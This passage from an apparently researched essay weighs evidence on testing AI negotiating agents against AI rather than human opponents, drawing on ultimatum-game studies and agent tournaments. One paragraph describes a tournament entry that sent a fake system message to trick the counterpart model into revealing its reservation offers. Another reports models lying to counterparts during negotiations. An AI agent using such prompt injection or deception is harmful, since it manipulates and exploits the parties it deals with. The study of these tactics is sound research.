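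Anthropic reportedly treats bargaining between agents as more than a technical contest. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had been consulting law firms on how lawyers push for a client while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. Colliander relays the account, which comes from two people with knowledge of the matter. The uses under consideration include haggling over goods, settling customer-service disputes and negotiating a better salary offer. The company has also considered having users sign a document, somewhat like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is studying what norms models should follow when negotiating with each other, how often an agent should check back with its user, and how suspicious it should be of the other side. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details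 are uncertain.

Treating machines as a single target population is also a problem. *Agentic markets* points out that the performance of language-model agents depends strongly on how developers set up and prompt them. Liang and Xu found that the split shifts when models from different companies meet, which suggests the same thing. A firm that expects to face other machines still has to decide which ones to test against and what instructions to give them.

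### Tactics that work on machines as well as people

AI opponents would also be useful for testing agents that will negotiate with people, provided the opponents react to tactics roughly as people do. A tester can replay the same negotiation against an AI thousands of times and change one line of the agent's instructions to see what difference it makes. This is hard to do with people because they remember the earlier negotiation.

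The largest body of evidence on this is a set of more than 180,000 negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues collected from a competition at MIT. Entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent and could test them beforehand in practice negotiations, such as one over a used lamp. In the round-robin tournament that followed, the agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale concerned only price, while the other two covered several terms, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them.

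Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant pursuing one's own interests assertively and competitively. In their first analysis, of about 120,000 negotiations, warm agents reached agreement more often in every kind of scenario, but earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. In negotiations over several terms, warm agents still earned more overall because they made more deals. Dominant agents earned more points per deal, but the two sides created less value together. Dominance made no significant difference to how often agents reached agreement.

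This matches what researchers have long reported about human negotiators. Warmth raises the chance of a deal and lowers the gain from each one. For example, a warm agent that closes 80 percent of its negotiations and keeps 45 percent of the surplus in each deal earns an average of 36 percent across all negotiations. A cold agent that closes 60 percent and keeps 55 percent earns 33 percent.

Some agents in the tournament also walked away when treated badly. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions said that "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning". Its counterparts broke off talks so often that it struggled to claim value. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both.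 The failure of "The Art of the Deal" is the clearest evidence that AI counterparts don't accept whatever they are offered. If they, like people, break off talks with ruthless negotiators, a test against them can expose at least the worst offenders.

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. That side may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves, so tests that give both agents comfortable alternatives could overstate how much warmth helps, say, a tenant with nowhere else to go or a large firm dealing with a supplier that depends on it.

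The obvious objection is that these outcomes were measured between AI agents. All of the agents in the first analysis ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so each was bargaining with the same model under different instructions. The agents' ratings of their counterparts came from the model filling in a questionnaire designed to record how people feel after a negotiation. The tournament therefore shows that warmth predicts success among copies of GPT-4o-mini. Anyone who concludes that people react the same way has to rely on the older research on people, which AI opponents would have to replace.

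The organizers also didn't assign warmth at random. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. The statistical model included only warmth and dominance. In Project Swap, where Anthropic controlled the instructions, ruthless agents did slightly better. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the models and what the agents were trading, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But a tester who had seen only one experiment would give a client the wrong advice about the other.

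The competition did include some human opponents. By the first analysis, 259 people had taken part in 1,550 negotiations with the agents and filled in the same questionnaire. Human and AI ratings of the negotiations had a correlation of 0.54, which Vaccaro and colleagues take as a sign that the findings on warmth extend to people. This is real support, but one set of ratings accounts for only about 29 percent of the variation in the other (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The ratings also record how people felt about a negotiation, not whether they would accept an offer. The organizers estimated that a reliable ranking needed at least 100 human negotiations per agent. With roughly 200 agents, they had fewer than ten per agent.

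The entry that claimed the most value shows why a ranking based on human opponents might look different. "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the model reading it treats them as instructions. According to MIT Sloan, the agent sent its counterpart what looked like a system message, asking it to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one, and promising that the answers would stay private. The agent then used those answers to bargain. A person would probably recognize the request as a trick and might well end the conversation. AI counterparts were also very dissatisfied, and Vaccaro and colleagues place the agent in the bottom 4 percent for the impression it left, though it would have ranked first on surplus alone.

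The overall winner, "NegoMate", better supports the case for AI opponents. Its instructions were to prepare by working out its goals, its walkaway point and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for value created, value claimed and the impression it left. Negotiation teachers have recommended that kind of preparation for decades, and there is no obvious reason it would fail with people. The competition therefore suggests that AI opponents are reasonable for testing preparation and general manner, but poor for testing tactics that exploit weaknesses particular to one kind of opponent.

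### Agents that beat models and people

A more direct test is to have agents bargain with both AI and human opponents. If the agents that do best against AI also do best against people, testers can rank them without recruiting anyone. The best recent evidence comes from the part of *PieArena* that involved people. *PieArena* is a project from Yale and other universities that ranked 13 language models by having them negotiate with each other.

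The human negotiators were MBA students at an elite American business school who had just taken a course in negotiation. They negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5, which in some cases had additional software to track the other side's preferences and plan each round. Each side had private information about its own goals and its best alternative to a deal. The two sides could exchange messages for up to six rounds.

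| Scenario | What the students did | Sessions | Deal rate | GPT-5's average share of the surplus, when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property sale, price only | Sold to GPT-5, in class | 89 | 92.1 percent | 60.3 percent |
| Job offer, seven terms | Acted as recruiter or candidate, as a final assignment | 55 | 92.7 percent | 46.2 percent |

The shares come from subsets of 68 and 40 successful negotiations, chosen so that each side spoke first equally often. In the property sale, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students with or without the additional software. In the job negotiation, the students were slightly ahead, but chance could explain their lead. Immediately before it, they had received coaching on negotiations with several terms.

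GPT-5 still did better than the students in the property sale when failed negotiations are included. Neither side got any of the surplus when talks broke down, so counting those sessions as zero lowers GPT-5's average share to about 56 percent (0.921 × 60.3) and the students' to about 37 percent. If GPT-5 annoyed the students, it did not lose enough deals as a result to erase its advantage.

Without the additional software, GPT-5 clearly beat other models at bargaining over a single price, so its success in the property sale fits the view that strength against AI carries over to people. The job negotiation fits less well. GPT-5 was also at or near the top against other models in scenarios with several terms, yet it had no advantage over the students, though coaching may fully explain that result.

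No other model negotiated with the students, so we can't compare how models rank with people and how they rank against AI. One agent's success in both settings shows that a model can do well in both, but not that other models would rank in the same order with people as they do against AI. Testing that would require several models to negotiate with similar groups of people, preferably including some models that score well by being aggressive.

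GPT-5 was also an unusually safe choice for the human test. An AI judge read the transcripts of negotiations between models and scored each agent's reputation, and GPT-5 had one of the two highest scores. Across the models, agents tended to take a larger share of the surplus when they had a worse reputation than their opponent or lied more often. Some models therefore ranked higher against AI opponents partly because they behaved in ways that people might resent. A human test would have been most informative for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lied in about 40 percent of cases by the judge's count, and xAI's Grok 4, which lied in about 11 percent.

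The human opponents were also students in a negotiation course, which teaches people to compare an offer with their best alternative and accept it if it is better. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, it trains them to act as though α were zero. The students had only course credit, feedback and a lottery at stake, so their refusals are weak evidence of what an irritated shopper or a small supplier would do. *PieArena* shows that a strong model can compete with people trained to bargain, but untrained people might be easier to exploit or quicker to walk out.

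The results with people described earlier are mixed. In Lewis and colleagues' study, the agent that did best against an imitation of a human lost its lead against real people, whereas Li and colleagues' self-play agent earned more from people than any of their other agents. The models in PieArena are far more capable than either of these agents and can explain an offer or adapt to an objection, so there is good reason to expect AI opponents to match human ones more closely today. That expectation is still untested, and Qian and colleagues' trading game shows why a similar average score is not enough to confirm it.

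### Whether people refuse real deals

The last argument is that people turn down low offers in the ultimatum game but may not do anything similar outside it. The game leaves out almost all the context of an ordinary bargain. The players usually have no past or future dealings with each other, no chance to make a counteroffer, and no claim to have earned the money they are dividing. If refusals depend on these conditions, an AI opponent that never refuses a low offer might behave more like a real customer than a laboratory participant does.

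*Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, a 2012 paper by the philosopher Francesco Guala, makes a well-known argument of this kind about costly punishment in general. Its main target is a different group of experiments, in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to reduce the earnings of those who contribute nothing. Many players pay, and this keeps contributions high. Some economists and biologists had concluded that such punishment explains how people cooperate in real life.

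Guala distinguished a narrow reading of the experiments, that they measure a psychological tendency under controlled conditions, from a wide reading, that they reproduce a process that sustains cooperation in the world. He accepted the narrow reading but argued that the wide one lacked the evidence it needed from outside the laboratory. He found no good evidence that people in the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation by punishing each other at some personal sacrifice. Historical studies of shared pastures and similar resources found that communities instead usually set up institutions that coordinate punishment, reduce its burden on each individual, and keep the same people dealing with one another for a long time.

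For AI negotiators, this would mean that the rejection rates in ultimatum games are real but that we can learn little about deals from them. A buyer who dislikes a price can make a counter-offer, ask someone else or leave a bad review, and she would lose less by doing any of these than by giving up the purchase out of principle.

Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr replied in a commentary printed with Guala's article. They argued that costly punishment is rare because so many people are prepared to carry it out. Potential offenders expect a reaction and behave, so there are few offences and little punishment to observe. Similarly, few offers are rejected in the ultimatum game, where most proposers avoid very low ones. But this reply makes the absence of punishment compatible with both theories, so somebody has to break the norm to show which is right.

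For *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had assistants break two everyday norms in front of passengers in the main underground station in Athens. The passengers were unlikely to meet the assistants again. Some confronted the offender, as the laboratory experiments would suggest, but most did not. In a later field experiment with Bettina Rockenbach, published in 2014, they also gave strangers a chance to withhold help from an offender. People punished offenders both by confronting them and by withholding help, and they were less likely to confront an offender when they could withhold help.

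In *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied 88 raids by the Turkana, East African herders who have no central government. They found that communities beat or fined men who deserted or acted like cowards. This is serious punishment outside a laboratory, but the community decided on it together, as Guala said he would expect.

These replies leave Guala's main point largely intact for confrontations between strangers, but bargaining is different. A passenger who tells off a litterer makes an effort and risks a quarrel for no gain, while a buyer who refuses an offer only has to stop typing. If she can turn to another seller, she may lose almost nothing by refusing. Her refusal would then not count as costly punishment, and economists who share Guala's view would call it weak reciprocity, meaning that people withdraw from partners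 who treat them badly. The AI negotiator still loses the deal, and a test can miss that loss whether or not the buyer made a sacrifice.

Field evidence also suggests that norms influence ordinary haggling. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020), Matthew Backus and colleagues analysed offers on more than 25 million eBay listings where buyers could propose a price. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. In the rest, people tended to answer a concession with a concession, and they were particularly likely to make and accept offers halfway between the last two, a preference that standard theories of bargaining don't predict. These patterns suggest that people have a sense of what is a reasonable next step outside the laboratory too, although the data can't show why any particular person refused an offer, since eBay users don't reveal their limits.

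The size of the sum is a separate reason to doubt laboratory results. A responder who throws away two dollars to make a point might not throw away two months' pay. Economists have tested this mostly in poorer countries, where a research budget can cover sums that matter a great deal to the players:

- In the United States, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues compared games over 10 and 100 dollars in a study published in 1996. Offers hardly changed, and some students turned down as much as 30 dollars out of 100.
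- In Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth varied the sum by a factor of 25 and had people play repeatedly. In their results, published in 1998, responders rejected less often when the sum was larger, and proposers in those games gradually learned to offer less.
- In Indonesia, Lisa Cameron used sums of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Her study, published in 1999, found responders more willing to accept a given percentage of a larger sum, but proposers did not move towards the selfish offer.

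Earlier studies had struggled to observe how people react to low offers when the sum being split was large. In Northeast India, Andersen and colleagues solved this problem with instructions that encouraged such offers. Rejection rates approached zero for the largest sum, about 1,600 hours' wages.

At those stakes, an AI counterpart that accepts every offer behaves almost as human responders do. An offer of 20 percent earns more on average than an equal split unless at least 37.5 percent of responders reject it, and the actual rejection rate was far lower. The case for AI opponents is therefore strong for very large one-off payments, at least where the responder has no alternative and the sum would change her life.

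A 2019 meta-analysis by Andrea Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies of how the size of the sum affects offers. It found almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game and a small decrease in giving in the dictator game. Most proposers apparently don't expect responders to be more tolerant of low shares when the sum is large, or don't want to take advantage of that tolerance. The review didn't cover rejections, so it is consistent with the Indian result. But it does mean that an agent that exploited the tolerance would be treating people in a way they seldom treat each other.

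AI negotiators currently work mostly on small supply contracts and sales of second-hand goods. The median item in Project Deal cost $12, and a person who refuses an irritating offer at that price gives up a few dollars at most. Salary negotiations, which Anthropic reportedly has in mind for its agents, involve far more money. But an employer and a candidate usually argue over a small part of the salary, and the candidate will have to work with the employer afterwards.

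## Whether AI responders reject unfair offers as people do

Critics of testing against AI opponents assume that these opponents accept offers many people would refuse, while supporters assume that they refuse roughly what people refuse, or that the difference seldom matters. Researchers can check this by making a language model the responder in an ultimatum game and recording which offers it rejects. Results so far range from a model that accepts almost any offer to one that rejects offers much below half the total.

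### Minimum acceptable offers from six models

The most detailed results come from Araujo and Uhlig, economists at Brazil's central bank and the University of Chicago. They had six models play both roles for sums of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. The model either decided for itself or advised a person, and the prompt described the other player as either a person or another AI. This gave 16 conditions for each role, and they ran each condition 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

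In the responder role, the model had to name the lowest share of the sum it would accept or, when advising a person, the lowest share that person should accept. This resembles the strategy method, except that nobody's earnings depended on the answer. The table shows averages over all conditions. Its third column gives α from Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α = m/(1 − 2m), where m is the average minimum.

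| Model | Average minimum acceptable share | Implied α | Average offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 percent | 0.002 | 7.5 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 percent | 0.12 | 44 percent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 percent | 0.15 | 23 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 16 percent | 0.25 | 33 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36 percent | 1.3 | 68 percent |
| Mistral 7B | 47 percent | 7.1 | 62 percent |

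GPT-5 mini behaves almost exactly like the textbook self-interested responder. At the other end of the range, Mistral's average minimum acceptable offer is higher than the 40 percent that human proposers offer on average, so it would reject many offers that people make to each other and accept.

If each model used its average minimum as a fixed cutoff, a tester would see an agent that offers 20 dollars out of 100 earn 80 dollars against DeepSeek and nothing against Llama 3.2. An agent that offers 50 dollars would earn 50 against either model.

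The averages also don't show large differences between conditions. Llama 3.2 required at least half in every pairing except when it decided on its own behalf against another AI, where it accepted small amounts. Self-play tests use that pairing, so a tester who had seen this model reject low offers from people could find it much more willing to accept them in the test.

When Llama 3.3 played another AI on its own behalf, the minimum share it would accept rose with the sum, from about 2 percent at 10 dollars to about 53 percent at 10,000 dollars on Araujo and Uhlig's fitted line. In the other pairings, its fitted minimum stayed below 8 percent. The villagers in Northeast India, by contrast, accepted smaller shares as the sum grew. So did DeepSeek and Gemma, whose minimums fell by about six percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum.

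### What GPT-5 mini offers to people

GPT-5 mini accepts nearly anything, so its own offers show whether such a model expects others to do the same. These are Araujo and Uhlig's estimates of its average offer when the sum is 10 dollars:

| GPT-5 mini's role | Offer to another AI | Offer to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for itself | 7 percent | 18 percent |
| Advising a person | 1 percent | 3 percent |

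When it decided for itself, the model offered far more than its own minimum, even to another AI, and it offered a person more than twice as much again. It therefore does distinguish between the two kinds of opponent. But 18 percent is still below the 25 percent that Araujo and Uhlig assume a person would require. On that assumption, GPT-5 mini gave up about 8 percent of the payoff it could have had from an AI, and about 60 percent of what it could have had from people. (It did not lose everything, because its offers varied and some were high enough.)

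GPT-5 mini did worse as an adviser, telling people to offer another person less than 4 percent. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that people who followed this advice would forgo about 92 percent of the attainable payoff. The adviser's role is the closer match to the real job of AI negotiators, since they nearly always work for somebody.

The 25 percent figure is an assumption applied to all people alike. Many of the responders that Henrich and colleagues studied accepted even 10 percent, so the estimated losses are too high for some populations. The advice to offer 3 percent is harder to defend, although even that might work in the places most tolerant of low offers.

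Other models erred in the opposite direction. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92 percent of the sum when it decided for itself, but about 20 percent when it advised a person. In one answer, Mistral advised a person with 10 dollars to keep one and give nine to an AI. In the abstract of a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig attribute such offers to the risk of rejection, which the models' explanations describe as the main danger, with generosity as insurance against it. They caution that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it chose the amount.

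### Stated minimums and actual refusals

Llama 3.3 70B stated an average minimum of 10 percent when Araujo and Uhlig tested it, but it rejected higher offers in another study. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had 40 copies of the model each accept or reject a given number of tokens out of 100. The copies began to accept when the offer passed 30. The model would therefore reject an offer of 20 percent in this test, even though it exceeds the minimum stated in the other. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the change from stating a minimum to answering an offer may not explain the whole gap.

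Fan and colleagues could also move the threshold. When they told the model to be altruistic, it began to accept at 10 tokens. When they put six worked examples in the prompt, the threshold moved between roughly 10 and 40, depending on how many examples ended in acceptance. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the model's internal activity associated with accepting or rejecting. By pushing the activity along that direction, they could target thresholds between 30 and 60. A tester could use any of these methods to build a responder that refuses offers below a set share, but would need data from people to choose that share.

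The instructions in bargaining tests probably make models willing to accept lower offers. Albayaydh and Zhao, summarizing earlier studies, write that language models reject low offers unless explicitly told to act as purely rational maximizers. Many tests of AI negotiators come close to this by giving each agent a formula for its payoff. A model that rejects an offer of 20 percent in an ultimatum game without such instructions may therefore accept an equivalent offer in a price negotiation.

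Self-play makes a responder's threshold hard to see. For all six of Araujo and Uhlig's models, the average offer was higher than the average minimum the model would accept. When a copy of Mistral that offers 62 percent meets another that requires at least 47, they agree, and the tester doesn't learn how the second copy would have responded to an offer of 20. A high agreement rate in self-play is therefore compatible with either a demanding or an undemanding responder. One exception is Gemma at 10,000 dollars, where the fitted lines put its offer to another AI at about 5 percent and its own minimum at about 16 percent, so it would refuse its own offer.

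The models are another limitation. Araujo and Uhlig ran all of them on an ordinary laptop except GPT-5 mini, which is a smaller version of a 2025 model. None had money at stake. A firm choosing a counterpart for a test in late 2026 would probably pick a much stronger model, and these figures are a poor guide to what that model would refuse.

### Studies that find human-like rejection

Some researchers have found models that reject low offers much as people do. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) reported the first prominent result, from the GPT-3 era, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, whose first version appeared in 2022. They gave the model a short scenario to complete rather than asking what it would do itself. In one example, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang four dollars out of ten, and the last sentence breaks off where Ms. Huang decides. They measured the probability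 that the model would continue with "accept" or "reject", and repeated this for every whole-dollar offer and for 10,000 pairs of names.

The largest of the five models tested in this game, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accepted offers at rates close to those of people. Its simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted 10 percent or less. With the smaller models, the size of the offer hardly affected the answer, so a tester negotiating against one of them would have found that raising an offer brought almost no extra deals.

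The large model also produced different results for men and women. Simulated men accepted two dollars from a woman 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man only 20 percent of the time. Aher and colleagues point out that experiments with people have repeatedly found gender differences, but not consistent ones. The 40-point gap could therefore reflect a stereotype in the training text more than real behaviour, and an average curve that looks right may combine inaccurate curves for different groups.

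A more recent example is Light Society, a simulator that Guan, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. Each agent is a language model with the profile of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and circumstances. In a single round of the ultimatum game, the agents offered 41 percent on average, almost the same as the 40 percent that Oosterbeek and colleagues found for people. They rejected low offers far more often than fair ones.

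Guan and colleagues then had 300 pairs play ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40 percent in the first round to 27 percent in the last. Rejections peaked at 19 percent in the seventh round and fell to about 2 percent by the end, despite the low offers. Guan and colleagues consider this consistent with repeated games between people. However, a responder who will meet the same proposer again can gain by refusing early, because the next offer may be better, and this incentive disappears in the final round. The ten-round results therefore do not show how much fairness influenced the agents' decisions. The single-round result is better evidence because refusing could not bring a later reward.

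Neither study shows that an ordinary AI negotiator rejects unfair offers as people do. The models in both studies were playing human characters, while the agents in most bargaining tests have no such role. Guan and colleagues advise treating their simulation results as hypotheses to test with real people.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked at how rejection changes with emotion. In experiments with people, sad responders refuse unfair offers more often than happy or neutral ones, and disgust raises refusals further. Tak and colleagues offered several open models all 47 whole-dollar splits of sums from 5 to 15 dollars in which the responder gets less than half. They induced sadness or disgust either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by directly altering the model's internal activity.

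Most of the models rejected more offers under sadness or disgust, as people do. A model could show this shift while starting from a much lower rejection rate than people's. The size of a shift can also be unrealistic. In a separate gambling task, a small Qwen model described as afraid in its prompt almost never gambled, however good the odds. In bargaining tests, the emotional content of a counterpart's instructions may change which offers the counterpart accepts, so two testers who describe the same seller in different moods could get different scores for the same agent.

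### Textbook findings or a stable disposition

The ultimatum game is one of the most widely discussed experiments in economics, so its results probably appear many times in a language model's training data. A model that rejects an offer of 20 percent may be repeating what was written about people. This matters only if the model applies a different standard elsewhere, as it might in a negotiation about car parts.

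The researchers disagree about how serious this is. Aher and colleagues say that their models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the experiments. To get around the problem, they wrote new versions of three of their four experiments, but not of the ultimatum game. Tak and colleagues suggest that their results on rejection were so consistent because the effects of emotion in this game are well represented in training data. Araujo and Uhlig concluded from their models' explanations that "Parrot Mode", their term for copying the experimental literature, played little or no role. This is weak evidence, given their own warning about those explanations. The wide differences between their six models are better evidence, because models copying the same literature should have produced more similar results.

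Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this question by changing the payoff for rejecting an offer. The study used twelve open models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Responders faced a fixed schedule of nine offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, with twenty games for each offer, so the result did not depend on what proposers chose to offer. Responders who rejected an offer received nothing in one version, as usual, and 40 points in the other.

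A responder who wants the most points should accept everything in the first version and refuse anything below 40 in the second. A model that merely reproduced the familiar human result would refuse at about the usual human level whatever the payoffs. Bin Tareaf found that only one model, the only one trained to reason step by step, set its threshold for accepting offers where the payoffs required. Two others moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. Another had one only in the second version, at the typical human value instead of 40.

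An overall rejection rate can't show whether a model rejects low offers in particular. A model that receives nine offers, refuses those of 10, 20 and 25 points, and accepts the six larger ones has a rejection rate of one third. A model that ignores the amount and refuses each offer with a probability of one third has the same rate on average. A tester who looked only at the rate might describe both as having human-like fairness, although only the first punishes low offers.

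Some evidence suggests that models that reason better follow the payoffs more closely in this game and behave less like people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, includes a 2024 ultimatum study in which agents with higher reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution than to the human results. Tak and colleagues found that models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, tend to maximize expected gains when the instructions set no other goal. GPT-5 mini's near-zero minimum fits this pattern. If the trend continues, a tester who upgrades to a stronger counterpart may get one that bargains better but is also more willing to accept a bad deal.

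There is little direct evidence from the ultimatum game on the strongest current models, apart from an experiment in Osaka that included GPT-5.4. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which had models choose between a sure amount and a gamble, gives some reason for caution in testing them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 often declined to answer, and in one task it declined 89 percent of the time when the prompt listed the gamble first but only 1 percent when the sure amount came first. The company's earlier Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always answered. Declining to answer is not the same as rejecting an offer, so these figures don't show which offers Opus 5.5 would accept. But they show that the order of the options, which has no bearing on the choice, can change a current model's response almost completely. Anyone who measures such a model's acceptance rate should at least swap the order of "accept"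 and "reject" and check whether the rate stays the same.

### When the average matches but the spread does not

A model whose average minimum acceptable offer exactly matches the target population's could still be a bad substitute, because one model often repeats the same answer where different people would give different ones. Araujo and Uhlig cut their repetitions per condition from 100 to 50 because the answers varied so little. For four of the six models, the size of the sum and the types of player accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in offers. Mistral and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5 mini were less predictable.

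Take an invented population in which a quarter of people will accept no less than 10 dollars out of 100, a quarter no less than 20, a quarter no less than 30 and a quarter no less than 40. The average minimum is 25 dollars. Now compare these people with a model that always accepts 25 dollars and always refuses less:

| Offer | People who accept | Proposer's average earnings from people | Proposer's earnings from the model |
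|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percent | 22.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 percent | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 percent | 37.50 | 75 |
| 30 | 75 percent | 52.50 | 70 |
| 40 | 100 percent | 60 | 60 |

An agent tuned against the model would learn to offer 25 dollars and expect to earn 75. With people, that offer would earn 37.50 on average, while an offer of 40 would earn 60. The model matches the human average, but its acceptance rate jumps at a single threshold instead of rising gradually with the offer, so the most profitable offer to the model is the lowest one it accepts.

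Common ways of scoring human likeness can reward this lack of variation. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, who measured how probable a model's answers were among people's answers in the same games. On average, the model's answers were more probable than a person's, although they varied far less than people's did.

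A model can score higher than the average person without reproducing the range of offers people make. Suppose half of people offer 50 dollars, a quarter offer 40 and a quarter offer 30. The expected score of a randomly chosen person is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. A model that always offers 50 scores 0.5, but it never makes the offers that the other half of people make.

Giving the model different characters to play can restore some variety, as the names in Aher and colleagues' study did, but this may not be enough. In another of their experiments, simulated people estimated quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's guesses vary widely, but with newer models, including GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer, perhaps because developers had trained the models to be truthful.

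A tester could also use several different models. The average minimums of Araujo and Uhlig's six models range from almost nothing to nearly half the pot, so together they produce a graded acceptance curve. If each model always applied its average minimum, a proposer facing all six would earn the most, about 55 dollars on average, by offering 17 dollars, which four would accept. Offering 47 dollars would satisfy all six and earn 53. If the panel included a second copy of Mistral, the 17-dollar offer would earn only about 47 dollars on average, and the 47-dollar offer, still earning 53, would become the better choice.

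The offer that looks best depends on the mix of AI responders in the panel, and that mix isn't matched to any human population. An agent's score against "AI opponents" therefore depends on which models the tester chose, how many of each, and how the tester prompted them.

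## Whether people punish an AI that makes an unfair offer

Most of the evidence that people reject unfair offers comes from games where another person made the offer. An AI negotiator might not make people as angry. If people accept low offers from machines, an AI opponent that also accepts them would be a fairly accurate substitute for a person, and tests against it would miss little.

For a long time, the best-known evidence suggested that people are more lenient with machines. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues had people play the ultimatum game in a brain scanner, sometimes with a human proposer and sometimes with a computer. According to a summary in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, participants rejected unequal offers from people more often than unequal offers from the computer. They still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though accepting them would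 not have benefited another person.

These refusals are hard to explain as punishment, because a computer has no use for money. Some responders may simply dislike getting the smaller share, whoever proposes it. An extra parameter in Fehr and Schmidt's formula can represent this. Let w be the weight that a responder gives to inequality when the proposer is a machine, where 1 means as much as with a person and 0 means none. She then rejects a share s when

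s < wα / (1 + 2wα)

A responder with α = 1 refuses anything below 33 percent from a person. If w is one half, she refuses anything below 25 percent from a machine, and if w is zero, she accepts any offer from it. At w = one half, she would therefore accept 30 percent from a machine but not from a person, and she would refuse 20 percent from either. Sanfey's result fits a w between zero and one. But the computer in his study could not argue, explain itself or act on anyone's behalf, so people may treat a modern AI negotiator differently.

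### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports the closest current test. In March 2026, the researchers recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka, mostly undergraduates, and divided them into three groups of 26. People in the first group bargained with each other. The second group bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive the points the AI earned. The third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but under a payment rule that could give the AI's earnings to another participant.

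Each person played ten rounds, with 100 points to divide in each. Player 1 made an opening offer. If Player 2 refused it, she made a counter-offer, and if Player 1 refused that, he made a final offer. Player 1's points kept 60 percent of their value after one refusal and 36 percent after two, while Player 2's kept 40 and 16 percent. One randomly chosen round determined the payment, at 40 yen a point, so two players could divide at most 4,000 yen.

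Two self-interested players would reason backwards from the last stage, where Player 1 could offer almost nothing and keep about 100 points, worth 36 to him. To satisfy him a stage earlier, Player 2 would have to offer 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36), leaving her 40 points, worth 16 to her. Player 1 therefore needs to offer only 16 points at the start. Hardly any participants offered so little, and neither did GPT-5.4, which opened with 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. When Fu and colleagues separately asked the model to explain its opening offers, its explanations mostly cited the value lost through delay and rarely mentioned equality.

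| | People facing people | People facing GPT-5.4 | People facing GPT-5.4 when a person could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3 percent | 86.0 percent | 97.6 percent |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5 percent | 1.9 percent | 0 |

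When nobody received GPT-5.4's earnings, people accepted almost exactly the same share of unfair offers from it as from each other. A responder who turned down 40 points could not come out ahead, because even if she got all 100 points in the next stage, they would be worth only 40 to her. People still refused GPT-5.4 eighteen times, giving up points to withhold them from a program.

Fu and colleagues report that all 18 of these refusals lost the responder points, compared with 11 of 15 refusals between people. This doesn't show that people were more determined to punish the AI, because the offers differed. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40, and a responder who refuses 40 and then makes a realistic counter-offer always loses points. Human proposers sometimes offered less, so a responder could refuse and ask for something better.

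Responders' behaviour also changed over time, which the overall rates don't show. In the last five rounds, they almost always accepted GPT-5.4's offers and were significantly less likely to accept an unfair offer from a person. In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who had faced people, and fewer said that they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers. With experience, the participants became more like Sanfey's. Fu and colleagues suggest that they may have come to see the AI's offers as less intentional. They may also have noticed that refusing had no effect, since GPT-5.4 kept no memory between rounds and went on offering 40.

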